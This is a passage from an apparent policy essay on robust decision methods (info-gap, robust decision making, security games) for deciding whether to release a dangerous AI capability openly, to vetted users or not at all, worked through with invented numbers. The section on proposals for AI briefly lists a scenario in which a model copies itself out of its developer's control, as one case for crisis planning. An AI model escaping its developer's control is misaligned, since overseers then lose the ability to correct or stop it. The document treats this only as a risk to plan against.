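These theorems give info-gap theory a firmer basis than Sniedovich allows, since the choices it recommends match those of an established rule. But they also mean that a developer can't avoid taking a position on how likely attackers are. A developer that requires 40 makes the same choice as someone who thinks *p* could be as high as 15%. Some organisations may find it easier to justify a limit on losses than a limit on *p*, and for them the requirement is a sensible place to start.

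They should still convert the robustness back into a probability and compare that with the evidence. A robustness of 14 means that vetted access would deliver the 40 that the developer required even if the estimate of *p* were too low by a factor of 15, which would put *p* at 15%. Thirty years without a catastrophic attack only show that *p* was probably below 9.5% before the new capability existed. If AI has raised the rate of attacks by more than about 60%, *p* could be above 15%, and vetted access might deliver less than 40.

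## Robust decision making and robust satisficing

When more than one quantity is uncertain, an info-gap analysis can be no better than the estimate it starts from. Robust decision making (RDM) tests options across many possible futures to find where each option fails, without starting from an estimate. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed it around 2000.

*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts robust decision making (RDM) with the usual approach, in which analysts predict the future and then look for the best response. People who distrust the prediction end up arguing about it instead of the plan, while those who trust it too much may adopt a plan that fails when the future turns out differently. RDM analysts start with a plan and search for futures in which it would fail.

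### The procedure

One example is the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a wholesale water supplier in Southern California. In 2005 the agency wrote a long-range plan to meet growing demand with more groundwater and recycled water, but didn't consider climate change. RAND helped it re-examine the plan in 2007.

In the first step, framing, the people involved agree on the options, the uncertainties, the measures of success and a model that links them. The water agency measured success by cost and counted the plan as a failure if supplying water and coping with shortages would cost at least 20% more than the best estimate used in the plan.

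Analysts then test each option against many futures, each a combination of assumptions such as a drier climate, more expensive imported water and a recycling programme that falls short of its goals. RAND tested the 2005 plan against 200 futures, and it failed in 120.

The next step, scenario discovery, is a statistical search for the simplest conditions that separate the failures from the successes. Of the six uncertain quantities in the water model, only three mattered, and only in combination. The plan became too expensive if precipitation fell by at least 10%, the amount soaking into the aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

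Finally, the participants compare trade-offs, revise the options and run the tests again. With all the improvements that RAND considered, the plan hardly ever failed, but it would have been harder to carry out. The agency chose more recycling, more storage of surplus water and regular reviews, which cut the failures from 120 to 25.

The agency considered probability only at the end, when it had to judge whether those three conditions were likely enough to occur together to be worth guarding against, so nobody had to put a probability on a drier climate before the work began. RAND, describing its own work, says the process built support even among ratepayers who doubted climate change.

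### Scenario discovery for a release

The same steps can be applied to the release example. Let *q* again be the chance that an attacker gets past the screening and safeguards, so that vetted access is worth 70 − 1,000*pq*. The developer again requires an expected value of at least 40. An analyst tests the options in futures that evenly cover every combination of *p* from 0 to 30% and *q* from 0 to 100%. The range for *p* includes the thirty-year limit, which is 28.5% if AI has tripled the rate of attacks. Open access meets the developer's requirement in 20% of these futures, vetted access in 33% and withholding in none.

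Knowing where the failures are is more useful. Vetted access always fails when *p* is above 10% and *q* is above 30%, and this region contains about 70% of its failures. The developer can do little to find out *p*, but its red team can test *q*. If the tests showed convincingly that *q* was at most 10%, vetted access would pass in every future with *p* up to 30%, and the developer would not need to settle where in that range *p* lies.

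The developer can also revise the vetted access option. Suppose stricter safeguards halved the attacker's chance of getting through but turned away enough honest users to reduce the benefit from 70 to 60. Vetted access would then pass in 40% of the futures, up from 33%. If the benefit fell to 50 instead, vetted access would pass in only 25%, so the stricter safeguards would make it less robust.

### Who pays after a terrorist attack

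RAND has applied RDM to terrorism, but to study who should pay for the damage from attacks, not how to prevent them. After 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, the US government promised to compensate insurers for losses from very large attacks if they offered cover against attacks of all sizes. The Act was due to expire at the end of 2007, and Congress wanted to know whether renewing it would cost or save taxpayers money.

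*Trade-Offs Among Alternative Government Interventions in the Market for Terrorism Insurance* (Dixon, Lempert and colleagues, 2007) compared keeping the Act, extending it and having no government programme. According to Lempert and colleagues, the model had 17 uncertain quantities, including the size and type of attacks and the behaviour of insurers and their customers, and the team ran it for thousands of combinations of values. For the likelihood of attacks, they started from estimates by Risk Management Solutions, which sells risk information to insurers. They could not reliably predict how much a future Congress would compensate owners without insurance, so they varied the compensation from none to all of the uninsured losses.

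Two of the 17 quantities best distinguished the futures in which the Act saved taxpayers money from those in which it didn't. One was the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, about twice the losses of 11 September. The other was the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover.

Some invented numbers show why that share matters. Suppose that after a large attack the government's guarantee costs $3 billion, and that uninsured losses are $20 billion with the Act and $50 billion without it, because fewer owners would have cover. If Congress compensates a share *c* of the uninsured losses, the Act saves money when

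$$3 + 20c < 50c \;\Rightarrow\; c > 10\%$$

The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had assumed *c* would be zero and concluded that the Act would cost taxpayers money. RAND found that almost any other assumption about *c* would have reversed their conclusion. Congress renewed the Act. RAND says its analysis contributed significantly to the debate, but offers no evidence that it changed votes.

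The study still used forecasts of terrorism, since the team expressed the likelihood of a large attack as a multiple of the company's estimate. But it showed that the dispute depended heavily on a number that both agencies had set to zero. An AI developer might also find that its decision depends less on *p* than on an assumption it had hardly examined, such as how soon a rival will release a similar model.

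The results were less encouraging for the attacks that most resemble catastrophic misuse of AI. RAND's full report on the project, *The Federal Role in Terrorism Insurance*, found that the Act worked well for conventional attacks but needed reforms to deal with nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological ones.

### RDM and info-gap on the same problem

Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, applied RDM and info-gap theory to the same choice between greenhouse gas emissions paths, where the climate might change abruptly beyond an unknown threshold. In both methods, analysts represent uncertainty as a set of plausible futures and look for strategies whose performance is insensitive to which future occurs. The two methods gave similar but not identical recommendations.

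The release example shows one way the two methods can disagree. An info-gap analyst who estimates *p* at 1% and *q* at 20%, and lets both be wrong by the same fraction, finds open access more robust for a requirement of 40. An RDM analyst who covers the whole range of *p* up to 30% and *q* up to 100% finds that vetted access meets that requirement more often. The RDM analyst doesn't need a central estimate but must decide where the range ends, which info-gap theory was designed to avoid.

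Hall has also pointed out that a robust choice usually gives up some performance compared with the optimal one, so analysts should show how much. If *p* is 1% and *q* is 20%, open access is worth 90 and vetted access 68, so a developer that chooses vetted access gives up 22 in exchange for protection against being wrong.

### A rule for choosing

RDM usually ends with a description of failures and trade-offs that people then have to weigh. Its advocates also tend to recommend a rule for the final choice, robust satisficing, which is to choose the option that performs acceptably over the widest range of futures. If *P* is the set of futures, *r* the largest acceptable regret and *μ* a measure of how much of the set an option covers, the rule is

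$$\max_{c \in C} \; \mu\big(\{\, p \in P : \text{regret}(c,p) \le r \,\}\big)$$

In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) give the most careful philosophical assessment of this rule. They note that RDM researchers usually define "acceptable" as having small regret but do not say how small, apparently leaving that to the decision maker.

They also doubt that anyone can defend the rule by its results. RDM is young, and many of the decisions it informs will take decades to play out, so there is little evidence that it leads to better choices. The central theoretical argument for it is that the best option under one's best guess may be terrible under other probabilities that the evidence allows. For instance, open access is the best option if *p* is 2% and by far the worst if it is 20%.

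Mogensen and Thorstad extend this argument to maxmin expected utility, which judges each option only by its lowest expected utility across a set of probability distributions. Suppose two vetting schemes do equally well when there is no attacker and equally badly against the most capable attacker, but only one stops moderately skilled attackers. Maxmin expected utility treats the schemes as equal if the set includes a distribution on which the most capable attacker is almost certain. Robust satisficing can favour the better scheme because it takes every distribution in the set into account.

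### Counting the futures

Suppose the developer accepts a regret of up to 35, measured at each value of *p* against the option with the highest expected value there, and the harm under vetted access is again fixed at 200. Above 46.7%, withholding is the best option and the regret of vetted access is 150*p* − 70, which reaches 35 at 70%. Vetted access is therefore acceptable for any *p* up to 70%. Where vetted access is best, open access has a regret of 800*p* − 30 and withholding has a regret of 70 − 150*p*. Open access is therefore acceptable up to 8.1%, and withholding is acceptable from 23.3% upward.

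The table shows how often each option passes when the analyst spreads the futures evenly over different ranges.

| Range of *p* | Open access | Vetted access | Withholding | Passes most often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100% | 8.1% | 70% | 76.7% | Withholding |
| 0–50% | 16.3% | 100% | 53.3% | Vetted access |
| 0–10% | 81.3% | 100% | 0% | Vetted access |
| 0–5% | 100% | 100% | 0% | Open and vetted tie |

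With the widest range, the developer withholds. With a range of 0–10%, withholding never passes and vetted access always does. The attackers, the safeguards and the acceptable regret are the same in every row, so the choice depends only on which futures the analyst includes.

Counting futures looks very much like using a hidden prior. In this example, it leads to the same choice between vetted access and withholding as a uniform prior does. Withholding passes more often than vetted access only if the range of *p* extends above 93.3%. A Bayesian who thought every value from 0 to the top of the range equally likely would also switch to withholding at that point, because her average *p* would be 46.7%, the break-even probability.

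### Is the count a probability?

Mogensen and Thorstad trace robust satisficing to Martin Starr's domain criterion from the 1960s, which is to choose the option that is best under the largest share of possible probabilities. Starr explicitly treated every probability assignment as equally likely. Leonard Savage had already objected to putting probabilities on probabilities, because one can average them into a single number. If every *p* from 0 to 100% is equally likely, the chance of an attacker is 50%. Someone who adopted RDM because nobody could justify a figure for *p* would then still be committed to one.

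They suggest a possible answer. If the evidence is too thin to support any exact probability, no member of the committee is the correct one, and the share of members who accept an option isn't the chance that the option is acceptable. Similarly, winning 60% of the votes in a parliament doesn't give a bill a 60% chance of being a good law.

They are not sure this answer will convince people, partly because RDM researchers often describe probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists. They also think the answer fails when the futures are states of the world, because only one of those is real. This is a problem for the release example. If *q* is how often attackers of a given kind get past the safeguards, it has a true value that the red team is trying to measure. *p* also has a true value if it stands for a yearly frequency of attackers. Counting futures then looks like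 a statement about how likely each one is.

RDM practitioners have a better reply, which is that they use the futures to find the conditions under which an option fails, not to choose an option by counting. Those conditions do not depend on how many futures the analyst tested on either side of a threshold. Vetted access has too much regret only if *p* is above 70%, open access only if *p* is above 8.1%, and withholding only if *p* is below 23.3%. Anyone confident that *p* is below 23.3% can therefore reject withholding.

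Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early study that presents its results this way. Robalino and Lempert (2000) compared carbon taxes, subsidies for cleaner technology and a combination of the two. They narrowed a huge number of possible assumptions down to 1,611 futures and identified the five quantities that mattered most. The axes of their main chart are the probability of severe climate damage and the probability that the economy departs from textbook assumptions. The chart shows where taxes alone do better and where the combination does. Readers can find their own beliefs on it, and two people with quite different beliefs may find that they support the same policy.

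This reply seems right, but the developer still has to make a judgement about probability, though a coarser one. If *p* were at most 9.5%, the developer could rule out withholding, though not open access. If AI had tripled the rate of attacks and *p* could be as high as 28.5%, only vetted access would be acceptable throughout the range, but withholding would be acceptable in part of it. The developer would then have to decide how seriously to take values above 23.3%, with little evidence.

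Scenario discovery also depends partly on the analyst's choices. In the earlier test, the region with *p* above 10% and *q* above 30% contained 70% of the failures of vetted access partly because the analyst tested no values of *p* above 30%. An algorithm that looks for the most common kind of failure will find different regions if the tested futures cluster elsewhere.

### Why settle for acceptable?

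Starr proposed counting the futures in which each option is best, instead of those in which it is good enough. Lempert and his colleagues sometimes compare their rule, robust satisficing, to Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which a person stops searching once they find an option that is good enough. Mogensen and Thorstad think this comparison doesn't justify the rule. Simon meant satisficing to save the effort of further searching, but people who use robust satisficing compare options they already have.

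They offer a different justification, from voting theory. If each probability in the set is a voter, Starr's criterion is plurality voting, in which each voter picks one favourite, and robust satisficing is approval voting, in which each voter votes for every option they find acceptable. A well-known weakness of plurality voting is that similar candidates split the vote.

This can happen in the release example. Suppose that the futures are spread evenly from 0 to 80%. Vetted access is best in 54% of them and withholding in 42%, so vetted access wins under Starr's criterion. Then a second screening firm offers a nearly identical service, worth 69 without an attacker and −127 with one. The original version of vetted access is now best in 27% of the futures, the new version in 28% and withholding in 41%. Withholding therefore wins, although the developer has only gained another way to do what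 it had already chosen. If the developer instead counts the futures in which each option's regret is at most 35, the original version of vetted access meets that limit in 87.5% of them and withholding in 71%, with or without the second firm.

Mogensen and Thorstad consider this more important for policies than for elections, because one can divide any policy into any number of versions. But they point out that approval voting reliably avoids the problem only if each voter's standard for approval stays the same when the list of candidates changes. A standard based on regret changes with the list, because regret depends on which options are available.

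Adding the emergency defence programme from the discussion of minimax regret, worth −100 without an attacker and 0 with one, changes the option that passes in the most futures from withholding to vetted access. With *p* anywhere from 0 to 100%, withholding originally passed in 76.7% of futures and vetted access in 70%. The programme does better than withholding when an attacker is very likely, so adding it reduces these figures to 66.7% for withholding and 68.3% for vetted access. The programme itself passes in only 55%.

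They therefore recommend a fixed threshold, such as an expected value of at least 40, instead of a limit on regret. RDM researchers defend regret by arguing that decision makers do not want to look foolish in retrospect. Mogensen and Thorstad think consistency matters more, and they also think regret is a poor measure of catastrophe. If runaway warming made the Earth uninhabitable and nothing could have prevented it, regret in the technical sense would be zero, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe.

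The hidden prior also matters less with a fixed threshold, at least when *p* is the only uncertain quantity. With a requirement of 40, open access passes when *p* is at most 6% and vetted access when *p* is at most 15%, as in the info-gap analysis. Open access therefore cannot pass in more futures than vetted access, however the futures are spread. But the choice still depends on the requirement, and a low enough one would favour withholding.

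The same problem arises when *q* is also uncertain. Vetted access passed more often than open access when *p* ranged from 0 to 30%. But if the analyst limits *p* to between 0 and 6%, open access passes in every future and vetted access passes in only 85%, because the safeguards barely work in some futures. The developer still has to decide which combinations of *p* and *q* to test.

Mogensen and Thorstad identify two other limits of robust satisficing. The rule might permit an option that is worse than another in every future, as long as both are good enough. They would avoid this by using the rule only to narrow the list, then choosing among the remaining options on other grounds. More seriously, approval voting is only one alternative to plurality voting. Others need no threshold, and one of them might be a better model for policy choices. Their argument therefore gives a reason to prefer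 robust satisficing to Starr's criterion, but it doesn't show that satisficing is the best approach.

### Proposals for AI

RDM is new to AI governance. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that AI developers' safety policies focus on preventing harm and include too little about what happens when prevention fails. Mengesha recommends RDM as an alternative to arguing over forecasts. Organisations that disagree about how likely a disaster is may still be able to tell each other what they would do if it began.

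Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans for a shared set of scenarios. An independent panel would choose the scenarios, such as a cyberattack that disables safety systems in biological laboratories or a model that copies itself out of its developer's control. Each plan would state what would trigger a response, what the organization would do and what resources it would commit. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps and conflicts. Companies might also post bonds, which they would forfeit if they failed to act when their own triggers were met.

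The registry would be useful if a disaster depended on several organisations acting together, but it is a looser process than RDM. The panel would choose the scenarios by judgement, whereas RDM analysts generate hundreds or thousands of futures and search them for unexpected failures. Mengesha's proposal is conceptual and includes no simulation of how well any policy would perform. It also concerns crisis response more than the decision to release a model.

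*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* likewise cautions that the suitability of RDM for frontier AI is largely untested. The same caution applies to older techniques, including cost-benefit analysis, decision trees and methods for weighing several criteria, so the lack of testing isn't a reason to prefer them to RDM. The review lists choosing a method for deployment decisions as an open problem, and suggests that developers' safety teams work on it with decision theorists and risk management experts.

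A proper test would need a model that connects a release to its consequences. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) recommends using several models instead of one and having experts and decision makers develop the solutions together. The cyberattack models by Murray and colleagues could be a starting point because they come with a record of how far the experts disagreed.

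Analysts could treat those disagreements as ranges instead of averaging them, test each release option against thousands of combinations of values, and look for the conditions under which it fails. They would have to add the effect of safeguards and the benefits of release, which those models leave out. The developer would then know better whether more red-teaming could settle the matter. The analysis would still cover only nine kinds of attack, because it would use only nine attack models.

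## Attackers who respond to the decision

A release can change who attacks, as well as how much harm they do. The release example so far includes only the second effect, because it assumes that a capable attacker either exists or doesn't, whatever the developer decides. But someone who wouldn't go to any trouble to get a tool for finding software flaws might use one that anybody can download. The National Research Council addressed a similar problem when it said that the probability of a terrorist's choice should be an output of the analysis instead of an input.

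If the columns of the table are "attack" and "no attack", comparing options column by column can lead to a bad decision, because the developer's choice affects how likely an attack is. Suppose an attack does 1,000 of harm however the attacker got the tool (the numbers here are new and invented). Open access is then worth 100 without an attack and −900 with one, while vetted access is worth 70 and −930. Open access is better in both columns, so maximin and minimax regret both select it. But if the chance of an attack is 10% under open access and 2% under vetted access, the expected value is 0 for open access and 50 for vetted access.

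### Types of attacker

The remedy is to make each state a type of attacker, defined by what that attacker would do under each option. Whether an attack happens is then part of the outcome. A release can turn someone into an attacker without changing their type, because the type already describes how they would react.

The attacker in the original table is committed and will look for a way to attack no matter what the developer does. The new table adds an opportunist, who attacks only under open access, and shows each payoff with its regret in brackets.

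| Option | No attacker | Committed attacker | Opportunist | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | 100 (0) | −900 (850) | −900 (970) | 970 |
| Vetted access | 70 (30) | −130 (80) | 70 (0) | 80 |
| Withholding | 0 (100) | −50 (0) | 0 (70) | 100 |

The opportunist raises the largest regret of open access from 850 to 970, because vetted access would have prevented the attack and still provided a benefit of 70. Vetted access still has the smallest maximum regret, so it remains the minimax regret choice. Opportunists give the developer no reason to withhold the capability, since vetting stops them.

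Attackers who respond to the decision matter more for expected value. If *p* is now the probability of a committed attacker and *u* the probability of an opportunist, open access is worth 100 − 1,000(*p* + *u*) and vetted access is still worth 70 − 200*p*. With *p* at 1%, open access is worth 22 more than vetted access if there are no opportunists, but it is worth less if *u* is above 2.2%. Thirty years without a catastrophic attack put no useful limit on *u*, because nobody could download the capability then.

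### Games in which the attacker moves second

Security researchers usually model responsive attackers with Stackelberg security games. The defender commits to a plan for protecting a set of targets, and the attacker observes the plan and picks the best target. The plan is usually random, such as a 60% chance of guarding a particular gate each day, so the attacker learns the odds but not where the guard will be today. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) reports that researchers have applied these games to airports, ports and trains, and later to wildlife parks.

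Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, studied a defender who doesn't know what the attacker wants. Bier (2005) explains the model in an earlier report with the same main title. The attacker places a value *a* on a successful attack, which can differ from the defender's loss, and each target has a chance *s* that an attack on it succeeds. In one version, attacking also has an opportunity cost *K*, which covers the resources used, the risk of retaliation and whatever else the attacker could have done. The attacker picks the target with the highest *as* and attacks only if

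$$a\,s > K$$

This condition can generate the types in the release example. Suppose the harms of 1,000, 200 and 50 reflect 100%, 20% and 5% chances of causing the same catastrophe. An attacker's type then depends only on the ratio of *K* to *a*.

| Cost of attacking, as a share of its value to the attacker | Options under which they attack |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | All three |
| 5% to 20% | Open access and vetted access |
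| 20% to 100% | Open access only |
| Above 100% | None |

The second row adds an attacker who was missing from the earlier table. This attacker would try to get through the vetting but would give up if the developer withheld the model. The payoffs against this attacker are −900, −130 and 0. The largest regret of vetted access rises to 130, and the minimax regret choice changes to withholding.

This is a more serious challenge to vetted access than the opportunist is, but the developer has two possible answers. If testing showed that the chance of getting past the safeguards was below 17% instead of 20%, the largest regret of vetted access would fall below 100, and it would again be the minimax regret choice. The developer could also apply minimax regret to a range of probabilities, which would favor vetted access if the chance of an attacker from the first two rows is below 85%.

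### Deflection, deterrence and secrecy

Bier and colleagues found that a defender may prefer to leave a target more vulnerable even when protecting it better would cost nothing. In an invented example, the defender values a warehouse at 100 and a dam at 1,000, while the attacker values them equally. An attack on the warehouse succeeds 60% of the time and an attack on the dam 50%, so the attacker chooses the warehouse and the defender's expected loss is 60. If better locks cut the chance of success at the warehouse to 40%, the attacker chooses the dam and the expected loss rises to 500.

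A developer could make the same mistake by blocking one kind of misuse so thoroughly that a group turns to a worse one. It could also push the group to a rival's model. Bier and colleagues found that a single defender responsible for every target does better than separate defenders, who spend too much on protection because each gains by sending the attacker elsewhere. Bier also describes the opposite case, in which one computer owner's protection against viruses helps everyone else, so owners spend too little. AI developers could face both problems, because a filter may send an attacker to a competitor, while a warning about that attacker would help the competitor too.

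When the attacker's opportunity cost is low, raising it makes spending on defence more valuable, because a little more protection may then deter the attack altogether. When the opportunity cost is already high, an attack is unlikely and extra protection is mostly wasted. Bier suggests that the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to more defence spending partly because they revealed that al-Qaeda's opportunity cost was lower than people had believed.

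In the basic model, the defender also does better by announcing its defences than by hiding them, since the announcement can steer the attacker towards less damaging targets. Bier lists exceptions. An air marshal can't be divided among flights, so it helps to hide which flights have one. The model also leaves out that some hackers attack well-defended systems because they enjoy the challenge.

Suppose the release example also included such a hacker, who ignored an open model but broke into a vetted one and did 200 of harm. Vetted access would then have a regret of 230, and minimax regret would pick withholding. This type seems far-fetched for catastrophic attacks, but the rule gives it as much weight as any other type on the list.

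### Minimax regret against an unknown attacker

Bier and colleagues give the defender a probability distribution over what the attacker wants. In *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty*, Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2014) argue that in counter-terrorism such a distribution can be nearly as hard to assess as the attacker's payoffs. They instead assume only that each payoff lies within a known interval.

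Let *xₜ* be the probability that the defender guards target *t*. The attacker gets a reward *Rₜ* for hitting an unguarded target and a penalty *Pₜ* for hitting a guarded one, so an attack on *t* is worth

$$R_t(1-x_t) + P_t\,x_t$$

to the attacker, who picks the target with the highest value. (If there is a tie, the model assumes that the attacker picks the target that is better for the defender.) The defender's own payoffs for each target are known. Let *v(x, A)* be the defender's expected payoff from plan *x* when the attacker's payoffs are *A*. If *X* is the set of possible plans and *I* the set of attacker payoffs that the intervals allow, the minimax regret plan solves

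$$\min_{x \in X} \; \max_{A \in I} \; \max_{x' \in X} \; \big[\, v(x',A) - v(x,A) \,\big]$$

The defender would have chosen plan *x'* if they had known *A*. The attacker responds to each plan separately, so the formula compares two attacks that may hit different targets.

The paper's small example has three targets and one guard. At every target, the attacker's reward is between 0 and 10 and the penalty is between −4 and 0, so the defender can't tell which target the attacker prefers.

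| Target | Defender's payoff if guarded | Defender's payoff if unguarded | Coverage under maximin | Coverage under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −7 | 1 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 5 | −6 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 3 | −5 | 0 | 0.22 |

Maximin keeps the guard at target 1 all the time because the worst outcome is there, even though guarding improves that outcome only from −7 to −6. If the attacker wants target 2, the defender gets −6 when 5 was possible, a regret of 11. Minimax regret spreads the guard's time across all three targets. An attack on target 2 then yields −1.16 on average, about 6.2 below the best possible result, and an attack on target 3 also falls about 6.2 short. Nguyen and colleagues give 6.2 as this plan's largest regret.

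That figure seems too low. Suppose the attacker's reward and penalty are 3 and −4 at target 1, 1 and 0 at target 2, and 0 and −1 at target 3, all within the intervals. Against the published plan, the attacker prefers target 1 and the defender gets −6.66. Covering the three targets with probabilities 0.4, 0.6 and 0 would have drawn the attacker to target 2 and given the defender 0.6, so the regret is about 7.3. The published algorithm searches for the worst case only approximately, which may explain the gap. The spread-out plan's maximum regret is still lower than that of guarding target 1 alone, so the comparison with maximin holds.

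The algorithm, called MIRAGE, starts with a random sample of possible attackers and finds the plan whose maximum regret against them is lowest. It then searches for the attacker against whom that plan does worst, adds this attacker to the sample and finds a new plan. It repeats these steps until the search finds no attacker against whom the plan does worse than it does against those already in the sample.

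The tests used computer-generated games with payoffs of up to 14 points in either direction and intervals two points wide. With 50 targets, the algorithm took about ten minutes. With 20 targets, it came within 5% of its final answer after nine rounds. These experiments show that a computer can find approximate minimax regret plans for games of this size, but not that the plans stop real attackers, because the tests included none.

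### Which unknown to investigate first

Nguyen and colleagues also use regret to decide what the defender should find out next. The defender can ask an expert whether the attacker's reward and penalty at a target are above or below the midpoints of their intervals. Each answer halves an interval, but only some answers reduce the largest regret, so the defender should ask about the targets where an answer is most likely to reduce it.

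The most thorough version of the method calculates the minimax regret after each of the four possible answers about a target, averages the four results, and asks about the target with the largest average reduction in regret. In games with five targets, this reduced regret the most per question, but it took about 20 times as long as the alternatives and was too slow for 20 targets. A quicker version assumes that the answer will rule out the payoffs that currently cause the largest regret. With 20 targets, this reduced regret significantly faster than asking about targets at random and took only 8% longer to run.

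The same idea applies to the release example. Suppose the developer knows only that a committed attacker's chance of getting past the safeguards is between 10% and 30%, and ignores the attacker who would give up if the model were withheld. At 30%, vetted access is worth −230 against a committed attacker, which is a regret of 180. Withholding has a largest regret of 100, so it is the minimax regret choice. The developer can pay for a red team or for a study of whether opportunists exist.

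If the red team finds that the chance is at most 20%, the largest regret of vetted access falls to 80 and the developer releases to screened users. If it finds a higher chance, the developer withholds as before. The study of opportunists can't change the decision, because open access has a much larger maximum regret whatever the study finds. The developer should therefore pay for the red team first.

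Experts may find it hard to judge whether a terrorist's reward is above a given number, such as 5. *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences* (Wang and Bier, 2012) asks them only to rank some targets. From these rankings, its method infers how much the attacker cares about each feature of a target, such as its population, and it includes one unobserved feature for anything the model has left out. Wang and Bier tried the method on ten American urban areas with two hypothetical experts. For one expert, the unobserved feature had 40% of the weight when the model included only property losses and population, and 18% when it also included air departures and bridge traffic.

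A high weight on the unobserved feature is a sign that the experts' rankings depend on something the model lacks. A developer could ask specialists to rank kinds of misuse by their appeal to attackers, then check whether the unobserved feature gets a high weight. But the method produces probability distributions based on the experts' opinions about attackers, not on observed attacks.

### Limiting what the attacker might be

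A plan based on intervals can be too cautious if it assumes that every unknown takes its worst value at once. Nikoofal and Zhuang (2012), in *Robust Allocation of a Defensive Budget Considering an Attacker's Private Information*, also place the attacker's valuations in intervals without probabilities, but add a "budget of uncertainty", which in robust optimisation limits how far the estimates can be wrong together. The "price of robustness" is the performance the defender gives up for protection against those errors. They apply their model to real data.

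In the release example, the budget can determine whether vetted access meets the earlier requirement of 40. Suppose the estimate of *p* is 1% but could be as high as 10%, and the estimate of *q*, the chance of getting past the safeguards, is 20% but could be as high as 40%. Vetted access is worth 70 − 1,000*pq*. If both estimates can be wrong, its lowest value is 30, which fails the requirement. If the budget allows only one to be wrong, the lowest value is 50, which passes. The budget is hard to justify here because weak safeguards attract attackers, so if the estimate of *q* is too low, the estimate of *p* probably is too.

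A better way to narrow the possibilities is to use what is known about how attackers choose. *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games* (Qian, Haskell and Tambe, 2015) cites research finding that terrorist groups, including al-Qaeda, avoid risk when planning attacks. The finding applies to the planners, who have limited resources, and not to the people who carry out the attacks. The defender may know that the attacker is risk-averse without knowing how risk-averse.

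They show that ignoring an attacker's attitude to risk can lead to very large losses. In their example, an attacker choosing between two targets gains 1 from hitting the first unguarded and 2 from hitting the second unguarded, but loses 1 if the chosen target is guarded. The standard solution guards the first target 40% of the time and the second 60%, so the attacker's average gain is the same for both. A risk-averse attacker prefers the first, where success is more likely. If the defender loses 100 when the first target is hit unguarded, its average loss is 59.6. Always guarding the first target would have limited the loss to 1.

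Qian and colleagues therefore find every target that some risk-averse attacker would choose, and pick the plan with the best worst case among those targets. In simulated games with 50 targets, this did better than the standard solution, maximin, and a method based on intervals, whether the attacker chose the worst of those targets for the defender or chose among them at random.

The interval method did worse partly because it treats each payoff separately and so allows attackers whose behavior makes no sense. A developer can avoid this by ruling out implausible types. Three options give eight possible patterns of attacking or not attacking. If the developer assumes that anyone who would attack under a stricter option would also attack under a looser one, only the four patterns in the earlier table remain. This excludes the hacker who attacks only vetted models. The assumption is easier to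 defend than a probability, though Bier's remarks about hackers suggest that it isn't always true.

Qian and colleagues also proved that their plan is the same as the maximin plan in zero-sum games, where the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. The game may be close to zero-sum when attackers want catastrophe for its own sake. A developer facing such attackers would learn little from studying their attitude to risk and would do better to study what they can do.

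### Poachers and recent work

Wildlife protection provides more evidence about how attackers respond, because poachers strike often. De Nittis and Trovò describe models that learn from past attacks and allow for poachers who don't always choose the best target. One algorithm, ARROW, combines such a model with minimax regret for parks where rangers don't know how many animals live in each area. In experiments, human participants tended to attack targets similar to those where they had succeeded in the previous round and to avoid targets similar to those where they had failed.

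Sinha (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures*, studies games in which both sides care about risk and the payoffs depend on events that neither side controls. He simulated poaching in Lobéké National Park using 1,592 elephant location readings that Krever and colleagues (2025) had grouped into ten areas for GUARD, their framework for building realistic test games. As the simulated poachers became more risk-averse, they spread their attacks over more areas, and the best patrol plan concentrated on the areas elephants visited most. Accounting for risk attitudes helped most when each patrol could cover only one area, and hardly at all when patrols could visit several.

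The study used data on real elephants but not on real poachers' choices, so it doesn't show how poachers actually respond. Sinha also proved that even approximate solutions to these games are NP-hard to compute, so there is probably no method that is fast for every large case. He describes a related 2025 method by Gan and colleagues that protects the defender against attackers whose responses are only roughly optimal. A defender can't use either method to find out how many attackers exist.

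### What carries over to a release

Security games assume a known list of targets, but a model that finds software flaws could expose almost any organisation that runs software, including many the developer has never heard of. Bier found that as the number of equally attractive targets grows, defending any of them eventually stops being worthwhile, and making attacks harder may work better. Screening users makes every attack that relies on the model harder, whoever the victim is, though it does little against attackers who have another tool.

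The games also need bounded payoffs, and Nguyen and colleagues assume that the defender knows their own losses exactly, which an AI developer does not. If the harm from a committed attacker under vetted access could be from 200 to 2,000, and the other payoffs stayed the same, the largest regret of vetted access would rise from 80 to 1,880, and a developer following the rule would withhold the capability. Knowing more about what attackers want would not resolve this uncertainty, which is about how much damage they would do.

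A release most clearly breaks the games' assumption that the defender can reallocate resources. A park can send its rangers somewhere else tomorrow, but a company that has published a model's weights can't recall them or see what people do with them. Rangers also have limited information, since they learn about poaching only in the areas they patrol. The games usually assume too that the attacker strikes after the defender has committed, but someone with a vetted account could behave well until the developer widened access.

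The defender's choices differ too. In a security game, the defender divides a fixed number of guards among many targets and can change the division every day. A developer deciding on a release chooses among three options and may be able to choose only once. The developer can still use the columns of attacker types, but not the formulas for dividing guards.

Those formulas fit the smaller problem of dividing reviewers' time among different kinds of suspicious activity, which a developer faces after choosing vetted access. The developer can list the kinds it checks for, move reviewers between them each week and choose accounts at random, so that attackers can't predict which ones it will examine. Minimax regret would keep the developer from assigning every reviewer to the most frightening kind of misuse when they can do little about it, which is the error that maximin led to with the guard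 at target 1.

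## Release in stages

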